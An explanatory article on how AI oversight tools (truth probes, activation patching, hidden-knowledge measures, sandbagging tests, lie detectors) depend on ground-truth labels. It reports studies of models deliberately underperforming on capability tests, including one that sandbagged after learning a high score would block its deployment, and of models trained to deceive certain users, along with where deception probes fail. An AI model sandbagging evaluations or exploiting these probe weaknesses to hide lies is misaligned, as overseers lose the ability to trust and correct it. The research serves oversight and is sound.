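# Oversight tools that depend on ground-truth labels, and what can replace the labels

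## Where ground-truth labels enter an oversight tool

An oversight tool is any procedure that helps people judge whether an AI system's output is correct or honest. Some of these tools examine the numbers inside the model, some question it in a particular way, and some retrain it. The overseer is whoever does the judging, whether a person, a team or another system that people trust. Most oversight tools use ground-truth labels at some stage, meaning correct answers that someone knows independently of the model being examined. This is a problem because people most want help with questions they cannot answer themselves, and those questions tend to have no labels.

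Such tools are needed because of how developers train language models. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model trained to imitate human writing may copy human errors, and a model trained to please human raters may make errors the raters cannot detect. In either case, the model may represent the right answer internally while outputting a wrong one.

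### A running example

Suppose a language model has answered 1,000 yes-no questions. Two hundred of the questions are easy, so an overseer looks up the facts and marks each of those answers true or false. The other 800 questions are too hard for her to check, and she wants to know which of those 800 answers are true.

She could assume that the model does as well on the hard questions as on the easy ones. That is probably too generous, and even if it were right it would give her only a proportion. It would not tell her which answers to trust. To learn more she has to get more out of the model: ask again with a different prompt, train it further on the 200 answers she has checked, or look inside it. All of these are forms of elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it knows or can do. (When the model has the knowledge but nobody can trust its output, researchers speak of the problem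 of eliciting latent knowledge.)

The overseer can look inside a language model by reading its activations. The model breaks text into short pieces, called tokens, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand of them, and these are the activations. The overseer can record the list at one layer for the last token of each answer, which gives her 1,000 lists of equal length, one per answer.

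A probe is a small classifier that takes such a list and predicts some property of the text, in this case whether the answer is true. Most probes in this field are linear. If a stands for the list of activations, the probe computes

p = σ(w·a + b)

where w is a list of weights as long as a, w·a means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score depends on how far along that direction an answer lies. The model itself does not change.

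Researchers often measure how good the scores are with the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen true answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. For example, five of the overseer's checked answers might include three true ones, with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. These form six pairs of one true and one false answer. The true answer has the higher score in every pair except one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. The calculation requires knowing which answers are true.

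### Five points of entry

An overseer can use ground-truth labels when she fits a tool, chooses its settings, decides what its scores mean, runs it on a particular answer, or tests it.

The most obvious use of labels is to fit the tool. In logistic regression, a computer adjusts the weights until the probe gives high scores to answers labelled true and low scores to those labelled false. A simpler method, difference in means, averages the activations of the true answers and those of the false answers separately, then takes the line between the two averages as the probe's direction. Both methods need someone to label the answers first. An overseer who trains the model on her 200 checked answers, or pastes a few of them into the prompt as worked examples, is using labels for the same purpose.

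Label-free methods replace the marks with another target. Burns and colleagues looked for a direction along which the "yes" and "no" versions of the same answer get confident probabilities that add up to one, which a computer can measure without anyone knowing which version is right. The overseer could fit such a probe on all 1,000 answers. The choice of data can still depend on labels, though. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that both labels were equally common. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) began with school mathematics problems that they had filtered to leave one correct and one incorrect solution to each. They then deliberately unbalanced the data in some experiments, because real data is often unbalanced. For example, most of the code that an overseer might screen for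 malice is harmless. Nobody could balance the 800 hard answers without already knowing which are true.

Labels are also used to choose settings. A probe that works on one layer of a model may fail on another, and results also depend on the wording of the prompt and the point at which training stops. Researchers usually try several options and keep whichever does best on a labelled validation set. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fitted a probe on every layer and kept the earliest one whose AUROC covered at least 95 per cent of the distance from 0.5 to the best layer's AUROC. If the best layer reached 0.90, any layer at 0.88 or above would qualify. The rule is sensible, but every AUROC in it is computed from labels. Canavan and colleagues used the layer where one label-free method had done best on the unmodified mathematics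 problems. In an experiment on very small training sets, Burns and colleagues used the prompt on which the model had been most accurate.

Developers can choose among runs of a fitting procedure without using labels. Burns and colleagues ran theirs ten times and kept the run that scored best on its own label-free objective. This works to the extent that runs with better scores are also more accurate, which people learn by checking against labels.

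Choosing a probe's orientation can also require labels, which is easier to overlook. A label-free method may find a direction that separates true answers from false ones without determining which end means "true". In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues attribute this ambiguity in Burns and colleagues' method to the probe detecting the contrast between two activations, not the absolute classes. In the five-answer example, reversing the probe changes every score s to 1 − s and lowers the AUROC from 5/6 to 1/6. Mallen and colleagues reverse a probe if its AUROC on labelled validation data is below 0.5. Burns and colleagues compute test-set accuracy both ways and report the higher figure.

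Counting the better orientation inflates a method's measured accuracy only slightly on a test of reasonable size. Coin-flip guesses scored this way average 69 per cent on five questions, but about 52 per cent on 400, the size of most of the test sets in Burns and colleagues' work. The more basic problem is that an overseer with no labels cannot tell which orientation is better, and a probe that is right 80 per cent of the time one way round is right only 20 per cent of the time the other way round. Burns and colleagues describe a way to choose in principle, using conjunctions. A true statement joined by "and" to a false one makes a false statement, which gives a hint as to which end means "true". The overseer in the example can choose more easily, since the choice is a single bit of information and 200 labels are plenty to settle it, provided the same end means "true" on the hard questions.

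She also needs a threshold, a score above which she will accept an answer. A threshold of 0.65 rejects one true answer, and a threshold of 0.3 accepts one false answer. Either way she gets four out of five right, and the AUROC is still 5/6 because it depends only on the ranking. Mallen and colleagues, discussing a detector for untrustworthy outputs, note that in practice the threshold has to reflect how serious each kind of mistake is relative to the other. But she cannot count the mistakes at a given threshold without labels. She could instead cut the scores in the middle, so that half the answers are classified as true, as Burns and colleagues did when calibrating the model's own outputs for comparison. This is fine on balanced data, but if 720 of the 800 hard answers are true, it rejects 400 answers, at least 320 of them wrongly.

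Some tools need the right answer every time they run. For example, an overseer might test a model by replying "Are you sure?" and flagging it if it abandons a correct answer. She can run this test on the 200 easy questions, but when the model changes its answer to one of the 800 hard ones, she can't tell whether it gave up a correct answer or fixed a wrong one. Labels for other questions won't help, however many she has. A probe doesn't have this requirement once it has been fitted and oriented, because it then scores a new answer from the activations alone.

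Labels are needed last for testing. Suppose the overseer holds back 50 of her 200 labels, and the finished tool classifies 40 of those answers correctly. She can estimate its accuracy at 80 per cent, give or take about 11 percentage points, but only for easy questions. She cannot improve the estimate by testing on the labels she used for fitting or for choosing settings, since a tool tends to look better on those than it is. Researchers have more freedom because they can experiment on questions whose answers they know. Canavan and colleagues scored every method against the correct labels of a held-out test set, while acknowledging that nobody would have those labels for real tasks beyond human ability. Mallen and colleagues explain that such a compromise is hard to avoid because, if human experts really did struggle with the questions, there would be no ground truth by which to measure progress.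 One answer is to simulate the problem and have experts who know the answers supply the ground truth. Canavan and colleagues worry about deployment, where an inadequate method may go unnoticed until it fails catastrophically.

In this field, "unsupervised" usually describes the fitting step. A method described this way may still use labels to pick a layer, to decide which orientation means "true", and to produce the accuracy figure that people rely on when deciding to adopt it. Mallen and colleagues call the method of Burns and colleagues "largely unsupervised", which is about right. Label-free fitting is still useful, because choosing between two orientations takes far less information than fitting several thousand weights, and an overseer with a few labels may have enough for the first but not the second. But an overseer with no labels cannot run the published procedure as it stands.

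### When the label is really missing

Ground truth can be obtained for some of the questions described as ones "humans cannot answer". *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026, and that OpenAI released another later the same day. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. Their formulas differ only in that the determinant puts a minus sign in front of some of its terms. As Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant grows only polynomially with the size of the table, whereas the new theorem shows that no polynomial number is enough for the permanent.

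No overseer could have graded that work against an answer key. Three days later, no mathematician had yet checked the whole of Anthropic's proof by hand, according to Zhang Jiaxin's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026). But both proofs came with versions for Lean, a proof checker that Leonardo de Moura first developed at Microsoft in 2013 to prove computer code correct (*Navier-Stokes and Lean*, Computational Complexity, 2026). In Lean, an author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program called the kernel checks that the proof follows from the stated definitions and axioms. Aaronson thinks this certifies the proofs well beyond what a journal would normally demand. A machine check can therefore produce a label even when people could not find the answer themselves.

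When Lean checks a proof, people still have to read the theorem's statement and its definitions, but not the whole proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and Lean checks only the first. The manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead. For high-risk cases, it recommends that someone write the statement in a trusted file and use a separate tool, a comparator, to confirm that the proof establishes that exact statement. Anthropic used a comparator when its Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, matching their statement against the one in Mathlib, a large shared library of Lean mathematics.

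If some of the overseer's 800 hard answers were mathematical claims with Lean proofs attached, she could run the checker, label the claims with accepted proofs as true, and add them to her 200 labels. She could not label the other claims false, because a rejected proof does not show that a claim is false.

A label is entirely unavailable only when nobody can check the answer in time or no agreed answer exists. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, work with examples of both. When a chess program plays better than any human, its evaluation of a difficult position may be right or wrong, but no grandmaster can tell which. A forecast also has a correct answer, but it isn't known until the event happens. That is too late for anyone who had to act on the forecast, but the outcome still shows how well an oversight tool did and provides a label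 for testing the next version. Canavan and colleagues raise the case of an AI system that breaks the law in ways humans would not notice, where the label may never arrive.

Legal judgement, the remaining task that Fluri and colleagues study, differs from the others in that two competent judges can disagree about whether to grant bail, and more time or expertise need not resolve the disagreement. The same is true of many political claims and some loosely posed research questions. There is no correct way to sort such answers into true and false, so the most one can ask of a tool is that it avoid giving them confident scores. Canavan and colleagues tested for this by mixing mathematics problems with political value statements and checking whether the value statements received middling scores. For comparison, they also trained a fully supervised probe with a target of 0.5 for the value statements.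 But that target is also a label. To use it on her 800 answers, an overseer would first have to decide which of them are matters of opinion, and people disagree about that too.

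## Tools that need the correct answer to each question they examine

Some far more technical tools have the same limitation as the "Are you sure?" test. In their usual form, they require a person to supply the correct answer to the question under study. These tools trace an answer through the model's components, measure how well the model ranks possible answers, or check whether test scores improve after someone tampers with the model.

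### Activation patching

Activation patching is a way to find which parts of a model produce a particular output. Researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another and see how the output changes. They have many parts to test, because each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately.

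The procedure that Zhang and Nanda set out in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) has three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and outputs "Paris". The researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in" and outputs "Rome". ("Corrupted" only means altered. Rome is the right answer to the altered prompt.)
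3. In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation of one component with its saved value from the clean run.

If the third run moves the output towards "Paris", that component helps produce the answer. The researcher then repeats the third run for every other component of interest.

To measure the movement, researchers use logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a wrong one, here "Paris" minus "Rome". Zhang and Nanda put it on a scale where 0 means no change from the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery:

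effect = (patched difference − corrupted difference) / (clean difference − corrupted difference)

With invented logits, the results for two components might look like this:

| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | Difference | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 8 | 12 | −4 | 0 |
| Patched, component X | 13 | 10 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Patched, component Y | 8 | 9 | −1 | 0.3 |

Component X gets (3 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.7, and most of that comes from a higher score for "Paris". Component Y gets 0.3 even though the score for "Paris" has not changed. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn about this kind of false positive, in which a patch that simply damages the model lowers the score of whichever wrong answer the model had scored highly, and so raises the difference. They advise checking the individual logits as well.

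This procedure uses the correct answer to choose the prompts, to decide which token's logit comes first in the subtraction, and to define success. For the prompts, *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) defines the clean input as one on which the model behaves correctly and the corrupted input as one on which it fails. Success is "recovery", which means recovery of the correct answer.

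Liang and Pan's *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) is a recent example of this dependence. They studied a small model that reasons in hidden vectors instead of written steps, and gave it arithmetic problems for which they could calculate every intermediate value. After corrupting the last input of a two-step problem, they patched in activations from a correct run and counted how often the model gave the correct answer. Patches at the answer position restored it every time, while patches at the hidden reasoning steps never did. They concluded that the last input bypasses the hidden reasoning and goes more or less directly to the answer.

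Human judgements can take the place of a factual answer. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for reward models, which score replies according to human preferences. The library uses the reply that people preferred for the clean run and the one they rejected for the corrupted run, so it still needs people to judge which reply is better.

Researchers can also produce the corrupted run automatically. To locate factual recall, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a form of causal tracing in which they added random noise to the model's representation of the words "Eiffel Tower" and then restored one set of activations at a time. This method doesn't need a second prompt, but it still needs the correct answer. It also provides no natural wrong answer, so Zhang and Nanda had to take "Rome" from the Colosseum prompt to calculate a logit difference. The choice of corruption also affects the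 findings. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found a peak in the middle layers that was two to five times higher when they added noise than when they swapped in another landmark.

### Asking "why A and not B?"

An overseer who does not know the correct answer can still run the procedure by using the model's own answer in its place. Suppose one of her 800 hard questions is whether a long contract permits a sale, and the model answers "yes" (A). She then changes one clause of the contract so that the model answers "no" (B). She does the three runs as before and scores each patch with the same arithmetic, subtracting the logit of B from the logit of A.

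Heimersheim and Nanda's version of the procedure already allows this, since it requires only two prompts that differ in some key fact or otherwise elicit different behaviour. Researchers can also avoid choosing tokens by using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the model's whole output in the patched run with its whole output in the clean run, so the calculation doesn't need a correct answer. However, Heimersheim and Nanda say that it also picks up a lot of variation that researchers may not care about.

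Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied multiple-choice questions partly by training probes to predict whether the model would select a given option. They found signs that the model settles on the content of an option soon after reading the last one, and attaches the letter to it only when it is about to answer. Such an account of how a model arrives at its choice could hold equally well for a bad choice.

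Without the correct answer, the overseer can trace how a model produced its answer, but the trace doesn't tell her whether the answer is right. If a model wrongly placed the Eiffel Tower in Lyon, she could trace "Lyon" through its components just as she could trace "Paris", and a component with an effect of 0.7 would get 0.7 in both cases. The trace might still help her. If the model's answer about a contract turned out to depend on the company's name and not on any clause about sales, she would have good reason to distrust it. But she would be judging how the model reached the answer, which could be right even if the method was bad.

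The choice of corrupted prompt also limits the explanation, because patching finds only the components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates the components that handle the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian locates those that handle language. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, and copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If an answer requires two components together, restoring only one does not recover the answer, but corrupting either one disrupts it.

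An effect measured on one component may also change when another component changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested this on a well-studied group of attention heads in GPT-2 small. When they altered an earlier head, the later head's effect changed by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size in the median run. This is reassuring for that circuit, though they treat the result as exploratory. Researchers who patch one component at a time generally can't find out whether it holds elsewhere.

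### Measuring hidden knowledge

Patching examines one output. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, wanted to know whether a model has more factual knowledge than its outputs reveal, and for that they needed a measure of knowledge that they could apply to both. For each question they collect plausible answers, sort them into correct and incorrect, and form every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. Given some method of scoring answers, the measure is

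K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

This is close to an AUROC calculated within a single question, except that a tie counts as a failure.

One test question asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo Buses" and "Volvo") and four incorrect ones ("BMW", "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis"), giving eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Scoring each answer by the probability that Gemma 2 9B would generate it put "BMW" far ahead and ordered only three pairs correctly, so K, the fraction of pairs ordered correctly, was 0.375. Asking the model whether each answer was correct, and scoring the answer by the probability of the reply "True", raised K to 0.625. A linear probe on the model's activations ordered all eight pairs correctly.

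Gekhman and colleagues call the first two scores external because they use only the model's output probabilities, and they call the probe's score internal. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score achieves a higher K than any external one. Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's K was on average 40 per cent higher, in relative terms, than the best external score's. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama.

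The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and for 56 per cent of the questions all 1,000 were wrong. They then added the correct answer to the candidates. In 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked this answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never produced it. Under stricter conditions, including a generation probability below 1 per cent, the figure was 7.2 per cent. Luck could account for some of this, depending on how many different wrong answers there were. With nine wrong answers, a random score would rank the correct answer first one time in ten.

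Gekhman and colleagues needed the true answer to each question so that they could add it to the list of candidate answers, have a second language model mark the sampled answers, and label the examples used to train the probe. The overseer could use a finished probe to score candidate answers to a hard question. But without the true answer, she could not sort them into correct and incorrect, so she could not form the pairs needed to calculate K.

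The same limit applies to the practical benefits. The model's single most likely continuation was correct 21.2 per cent of the time on average, and the answer the probe ranked highest among 1,000 samples was correct 23.7 per cent of the time. When the true answer was added wherever the samples lacked it, the probe's top-ranked answer was correct 32.0 per cent of the time. An overseer who doesn't know the true answers can get only the first improvement, because the second requires adding them.

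### A shifted threshold

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that when a probe finds information missing from a model's answers, most of that information is already visible in the output logits. They asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, and the model answered "yes" every time, so it was right exactly half the time. A probe on its activations, however, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, so the activations appeared to contain a lot of information about validity that was missing from the answers.

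Villuri and colleagues then ranked the conclusions by margin, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". This gave an AUROC of 0.887 without a probe or any training. The model outputs "yes" whenever the margin is above zero, and the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so even the most doubtful conclusions got a "yes". Fitting a new threshold of about 2.93 raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. For example, a valid conclusion with a margin of 3.4 and an invalid one with a margin of 2.5 both get "yes" under the old threshold, but the new one classifies both correctly. In an 8-billion-parameter version of the model, the margin reached an AUROC of 0.980 and the probe 0.989, so access to the model's internals added very little.

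This is a strong objection to any claim that compares a probe with a model's yes-or-no answers, but a weaker one to the results *Inside-Out* reports using K. Like the AUROC, K depends only on ranking, so a shifted threshold cannot explain a 40 per cent gap in it. Gekhman and colleagues also included an output-based score, the probability of "True", among those the probe had to beat. The comparable figure from Villuri and colleagues is the difference in AUROC between probe and margin, which was 0.076 in the smallest model and 0.008 in the largest. Their tasks were synthetic exercises in checking a conclusion, whereas *Inside-Out* tested recall of obscure facts, and a model may well be worse at expressing one kind of knowledge than the other.

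This result appeals to the overseer because correcting a threshold is much easier than fitting a probe. But Villuri and colleagues used labels to choose their threshold, fitting it on 29 types of logical argument and testing it on the thirtieth, with each type held out in turn. Without labels for the hard questions, the overseer has several options, each with some drawback.

The overseer could cut the margins at the median, which did just as well in the researchers' experiment (81.0 per cent). This requires no individual labels, but she would need to know the proportion of valid conclusions. The researchers knew it was half because they had built the dataset that way. The overseer does not know the proportion for her 800 answers.

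She could set a threshold on her 200 easy questions and use it on the hard ones. Villuri and colleagues found that a threshold transferred well to new types of argument under the same prompt. It transferred only partly across different wordings of the prompt, and accuracy fell to between 63 and 75 per cent where the offsets differed by two standard deviations. They did not test whether a threshold transfers from easy questions to hard ones. Adding four worked examples to the prompt brought the average margin almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy to about 82 per cent, but those examples also need labels.

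One correction that needs no labels is to put placeholder text into the prompt, measure how far the model leans towards "yes", and subtract that lean. It reached only 55.9 per cent here, because the estimated lean varied widely with the choice of placeholder. Letting the model reason at length before answering also needed no labels and reached 90.2 per cent, but it adds computation, so it does more than correct the threshold.

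Before any of this, the overseer has to know the margin's orientation. When Villuri and colleagues told a 4-billion-parameter model to answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise, one ordering of the options gave an AUROC of 0.03. The model's answers were almost perfectly reversed, which no threshold can fix. This is the same orientation problem as before, now in the model's own output. Once she knows the orientation, the overseer could skip the threshold and recheck the answers with the lowest margins first.

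### Tests for deliberate underperformance

Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release. A model that deliberately does badly on these tests, which is called sandbagging, would look safer than it is. One family of tests for sandbagging disturbs the model and checks whether its score rises. Random damage should lower an honest model's score, but it might raise a sandbagging model's score by disrupting whatever is holding it back.

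Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, add random noise of increasing strength to a model's weights and divide the best accuracy under noise by the accuracy without it. The average ratio ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for models answering normally and from 1.18 to more than 10 for sandbagging models. In one case, the model Mistral Large had learned from a developer's note that a high score would prevent its deployment, and noise raised its accuracy on 30 mathematics problems from 66.6 to 100 per cent.

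The method needs correct answers to measure accuracy, although they call it unsupervised and it doesn't train on those answers. Both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio are accuracies, and they also use accuracy to pick the best result from hundreds of noisy copies. If noise changed the model's answers to 50 of the overseer's 800 hard questions, she could count the changes but couldn't tell whether the model had improved.

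The test also did worse under more adversarial conditions. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built five models, some of which were sandbagging, and another team tried to identify which ones. In a later analysis, noise gave an average ratio of 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it was not. This difference was too small and inconsistent to rely on.

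Fine-tuning each model on a single correct solution to a task worked better, and later analysis confirmed that it fully restored the abilities of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved honest models too, by 10 percentage points in one case, so a gain does not prove that a model was holding back. The detecting team used the answer key twice, once to find a correct solution and again to choose the point in training with the largest gain.

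Taylor and colleagues note that nobody may be able to write a reference solution for open-ended work such as research. Developers could then reward good results, if someone can judge them, or train on checkable tasks and hope that the effect carries over to other tasks. Training one of the sandbagging models on other tasks did not improve its score on the single computer-security task where it underperformed. Taylor and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that a model might perform well wherever answers are easy to verify and keep underperforming elsewhere.

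## Probes fitted on labelled true and false statements

A supervised probe needs labels only while someone is building it, unlike a sandbagging test, which needs an answer key every time it runs. The overseer can compare the probe's scores with the truth only on the 200 answers she was able to check, so it is hard for her to work out what the scores measure on the 800 hard ones.

### Fitting a probe step by step

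The procedure varies little across published work. The overseer labels some texts and records the model's activations on each, usually at the last token or averaged over the reply. She then uses the labels to fit the probe's weights, choose a layer and set a threshold.

The labels can mark whether a statement is true or whether the model is lying. A model can say something false by mistake, so labelling lies takes more work. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie only if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer on a statement it otherwise answers correctly. Applying this rule requires knowing the right answer and running the model again without the instruction. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the system prompt, which would reveal whether the model was told to deceive.

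To fit the weights, let s = w·a + b be the probe's raw score for a text, and let y be +1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. Regularized logistic regression finds the w and b that minimize

loss = (1/N) Σ log(1 + e^(−y·s)) + λ‖w‖²

where N is the number of texts. A true text with a score of 2 adds 0.13 to the sum, and a false text with the same score adds 2.13. A probe that gives every text a score of 0 gets an average of 0.69. The last term penalizes large weights. It is there because an overseer with 200 labels and several thousand weights can usually find many directions that separate her examples perfectly. The penalty selects one of them, but it contains no information about which would still work on other questions.

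In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on held-out training data. For two of their probes, this gave layers 4 and 5, which looked too early, so they chose again using a separate labelled set of role-play dialogues and got layers 22 and 36. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) fitted their simpler probes on six layers and averaged those with a training loss below 0.6. This rule needs no extra labelled set, but the training loss still depends on labels.

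Researchers often set the threshold so that the probe flags 1 per cent of ordinary honest texts, which they can do without any examples of lies. A probe with a high AUROC can still catch few lies at this threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for false statements by AI agents that had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8 per cent of deceptive runs at a 2 per cent false-alarm rate and 18.9 per cent at 1 per cent. Mistakes in setting the threshold can also go unnoticed. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported a probe that caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and the figure fell to 73.2 per cent.

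### Perfect aliasing

Even when a probe fits every label, it can be unclear what the probe measures. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with one of two letters, and the prompt changes what the letters mean from trial to trial.

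| Trial | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally, flag is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ally, flag is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival, flag is 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rival, flag is 0 | 0 | 1 |

On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer always agree. A probe fitted to predict the true bit on these trials therefore uses the same activations and labels as one fitted to predict the prescribed answer, and ends up with the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. The trials can't be used to tell which of the two properties the probe measures.

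On rival trials the two properties are opposites. Take any pair of rival trials, one with a true bit of 1 and one with a true bit of 0. Judged as a truth probe, the probe ranks the pair correctly if the first trial gets the higher score. Judged as a prescribed-answer probe, it ranks the pair correctly if the second does, because the labels are reversed. One of these must happen unless the scores tie, in which case each reading gets half a point. Averaging over all such pairs gives

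AUROC for truth + AUROC for prescribed answer = 1

This follows from the labels alone, so it holds for every model and every layer. A truth AUROC of 0.1 on rival trials is the same finding as a prescribed-answer AUROC of 0.9. We can't conclude from the 0.1 that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered falsely on every rival trial. Probes fitted on ally trials at the final layer had an average truth AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, across three training runs. Probes fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 in all three. Both kinds of probe used the same activations, so the true bit was still recoverable from them even though the ally-fitted probes ranked the rival trials almost exactly backwards.

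Aliasing does not always produce a reversed probe. Two other models learned to give rivals the same value regardless of the true bit, and their ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. An overseer with only ally examples could not have distinguished these cases from the reversed ones. Holding back some ally trials for validation doesn't help, because the two labels agree on those too.

In a second experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B, without any reward training, 15 differently worded instructions about how to answer rivals. Probes fitted separately on each wording's ally trials had truth AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, as if some wordings had inverted the model's representation of truth. But a single probe, fitted on one reference wording and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe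 0.986 on the same rival trials, though both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly.

Freezing is not always better, however. Probes fitted on the main game and then frozen scored as low as 0.282 on a harder version, in which the model has to work out the secret bit by comparing two quantities. Refitted probes reached 1.000. The main game's prompt states the bit, so a perfect probe may just be detecting a stored copy of the prompt. The refitted result is some evidence against this, because in one model the inferred bit became readable only after layer 16, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. But no model reliably deceived rivals about a bit it had to infer in any of the tested set-ups, so the most striking result, 0.006 against 1.000, comes from the version with the bit in the prompt.

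The comparison between the two ways of fitting is also uneven, because the mixed probes had about 700 examples and the ally-fitted ones about 350. Jayabahu did not test them with equal numbers. A greater, practical obstacle is that mixed fitting requires labelled examples of the model deceiving a rival, and an overseer who has not yet caught the model doing this has none.

### Role-play and other stress tests

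A probe fitted on ordinary training data could be measuring many more properties than one fitted on data from the game. True statements are usually also the more likely ones, the ones the instructions call for, and the ones that the character the model is playing would believe.

To find out what existing probes measure, von Klinski and colleagues had three language models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject the relevant facts, such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. They kept 8,916 responses after checking by hand that the assistant was right and the character wrong. They counted the character's answer as a lie because it contradicts what the model asserts when it has no incentive to say otherwise.

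Most of the eight earlier probes initially had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every false reply came after a prompt that set up a character, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. The researchers then placed both the true and false replies after the character's prompt, and some probes scored below chance. They also built a compliance test in which only the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction. For example, if the instruction is to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, the probe has to rank "(13)" above "[11]".

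| What the probe was fitted on | Each reply after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

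All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on compliance, and the exception had already ranked the role-play replies backwards. This is good evidence that many probes are sensitive to whether a reply follows instructions. That sensitivity can't fully explain the role-play failures, because the probes in the first and fourth rows did terribly on the compliance test but still did well after the character's prompt, where the true reply also goes against the instructions.

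The new probe is still a plain logistic regression on simple facts. von Klinski and colleagues added questions where the system prompt tells the model to answer wrongly, inserted both right and wrong answers as replies, and labelled each reply by whether it was factually correct. The correct reply therefore violates the instruction, much as the true answer differs from the prescribed one in Jayabahu's rival trials. von Klinski and colleagues point out that a perfect compliance score is unsurprising after such training. The 0.976 is more impressive, because the training data contained no flat-earthers or astronomers, and the new probe scored at least 0.900 on the role-play data for all three models.

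Other confounders probably remain undiscovered. With Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the compliance test and on similar tests for likelihood and a character's private beliefs, yet it scored 0.171 after the character's prompt. The experiments used only single questions and models of at most 70 billion parameters. In a long conversation, however, a model may drift into a role without any prompt telling it to.

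### A separate probe for each kind of deception

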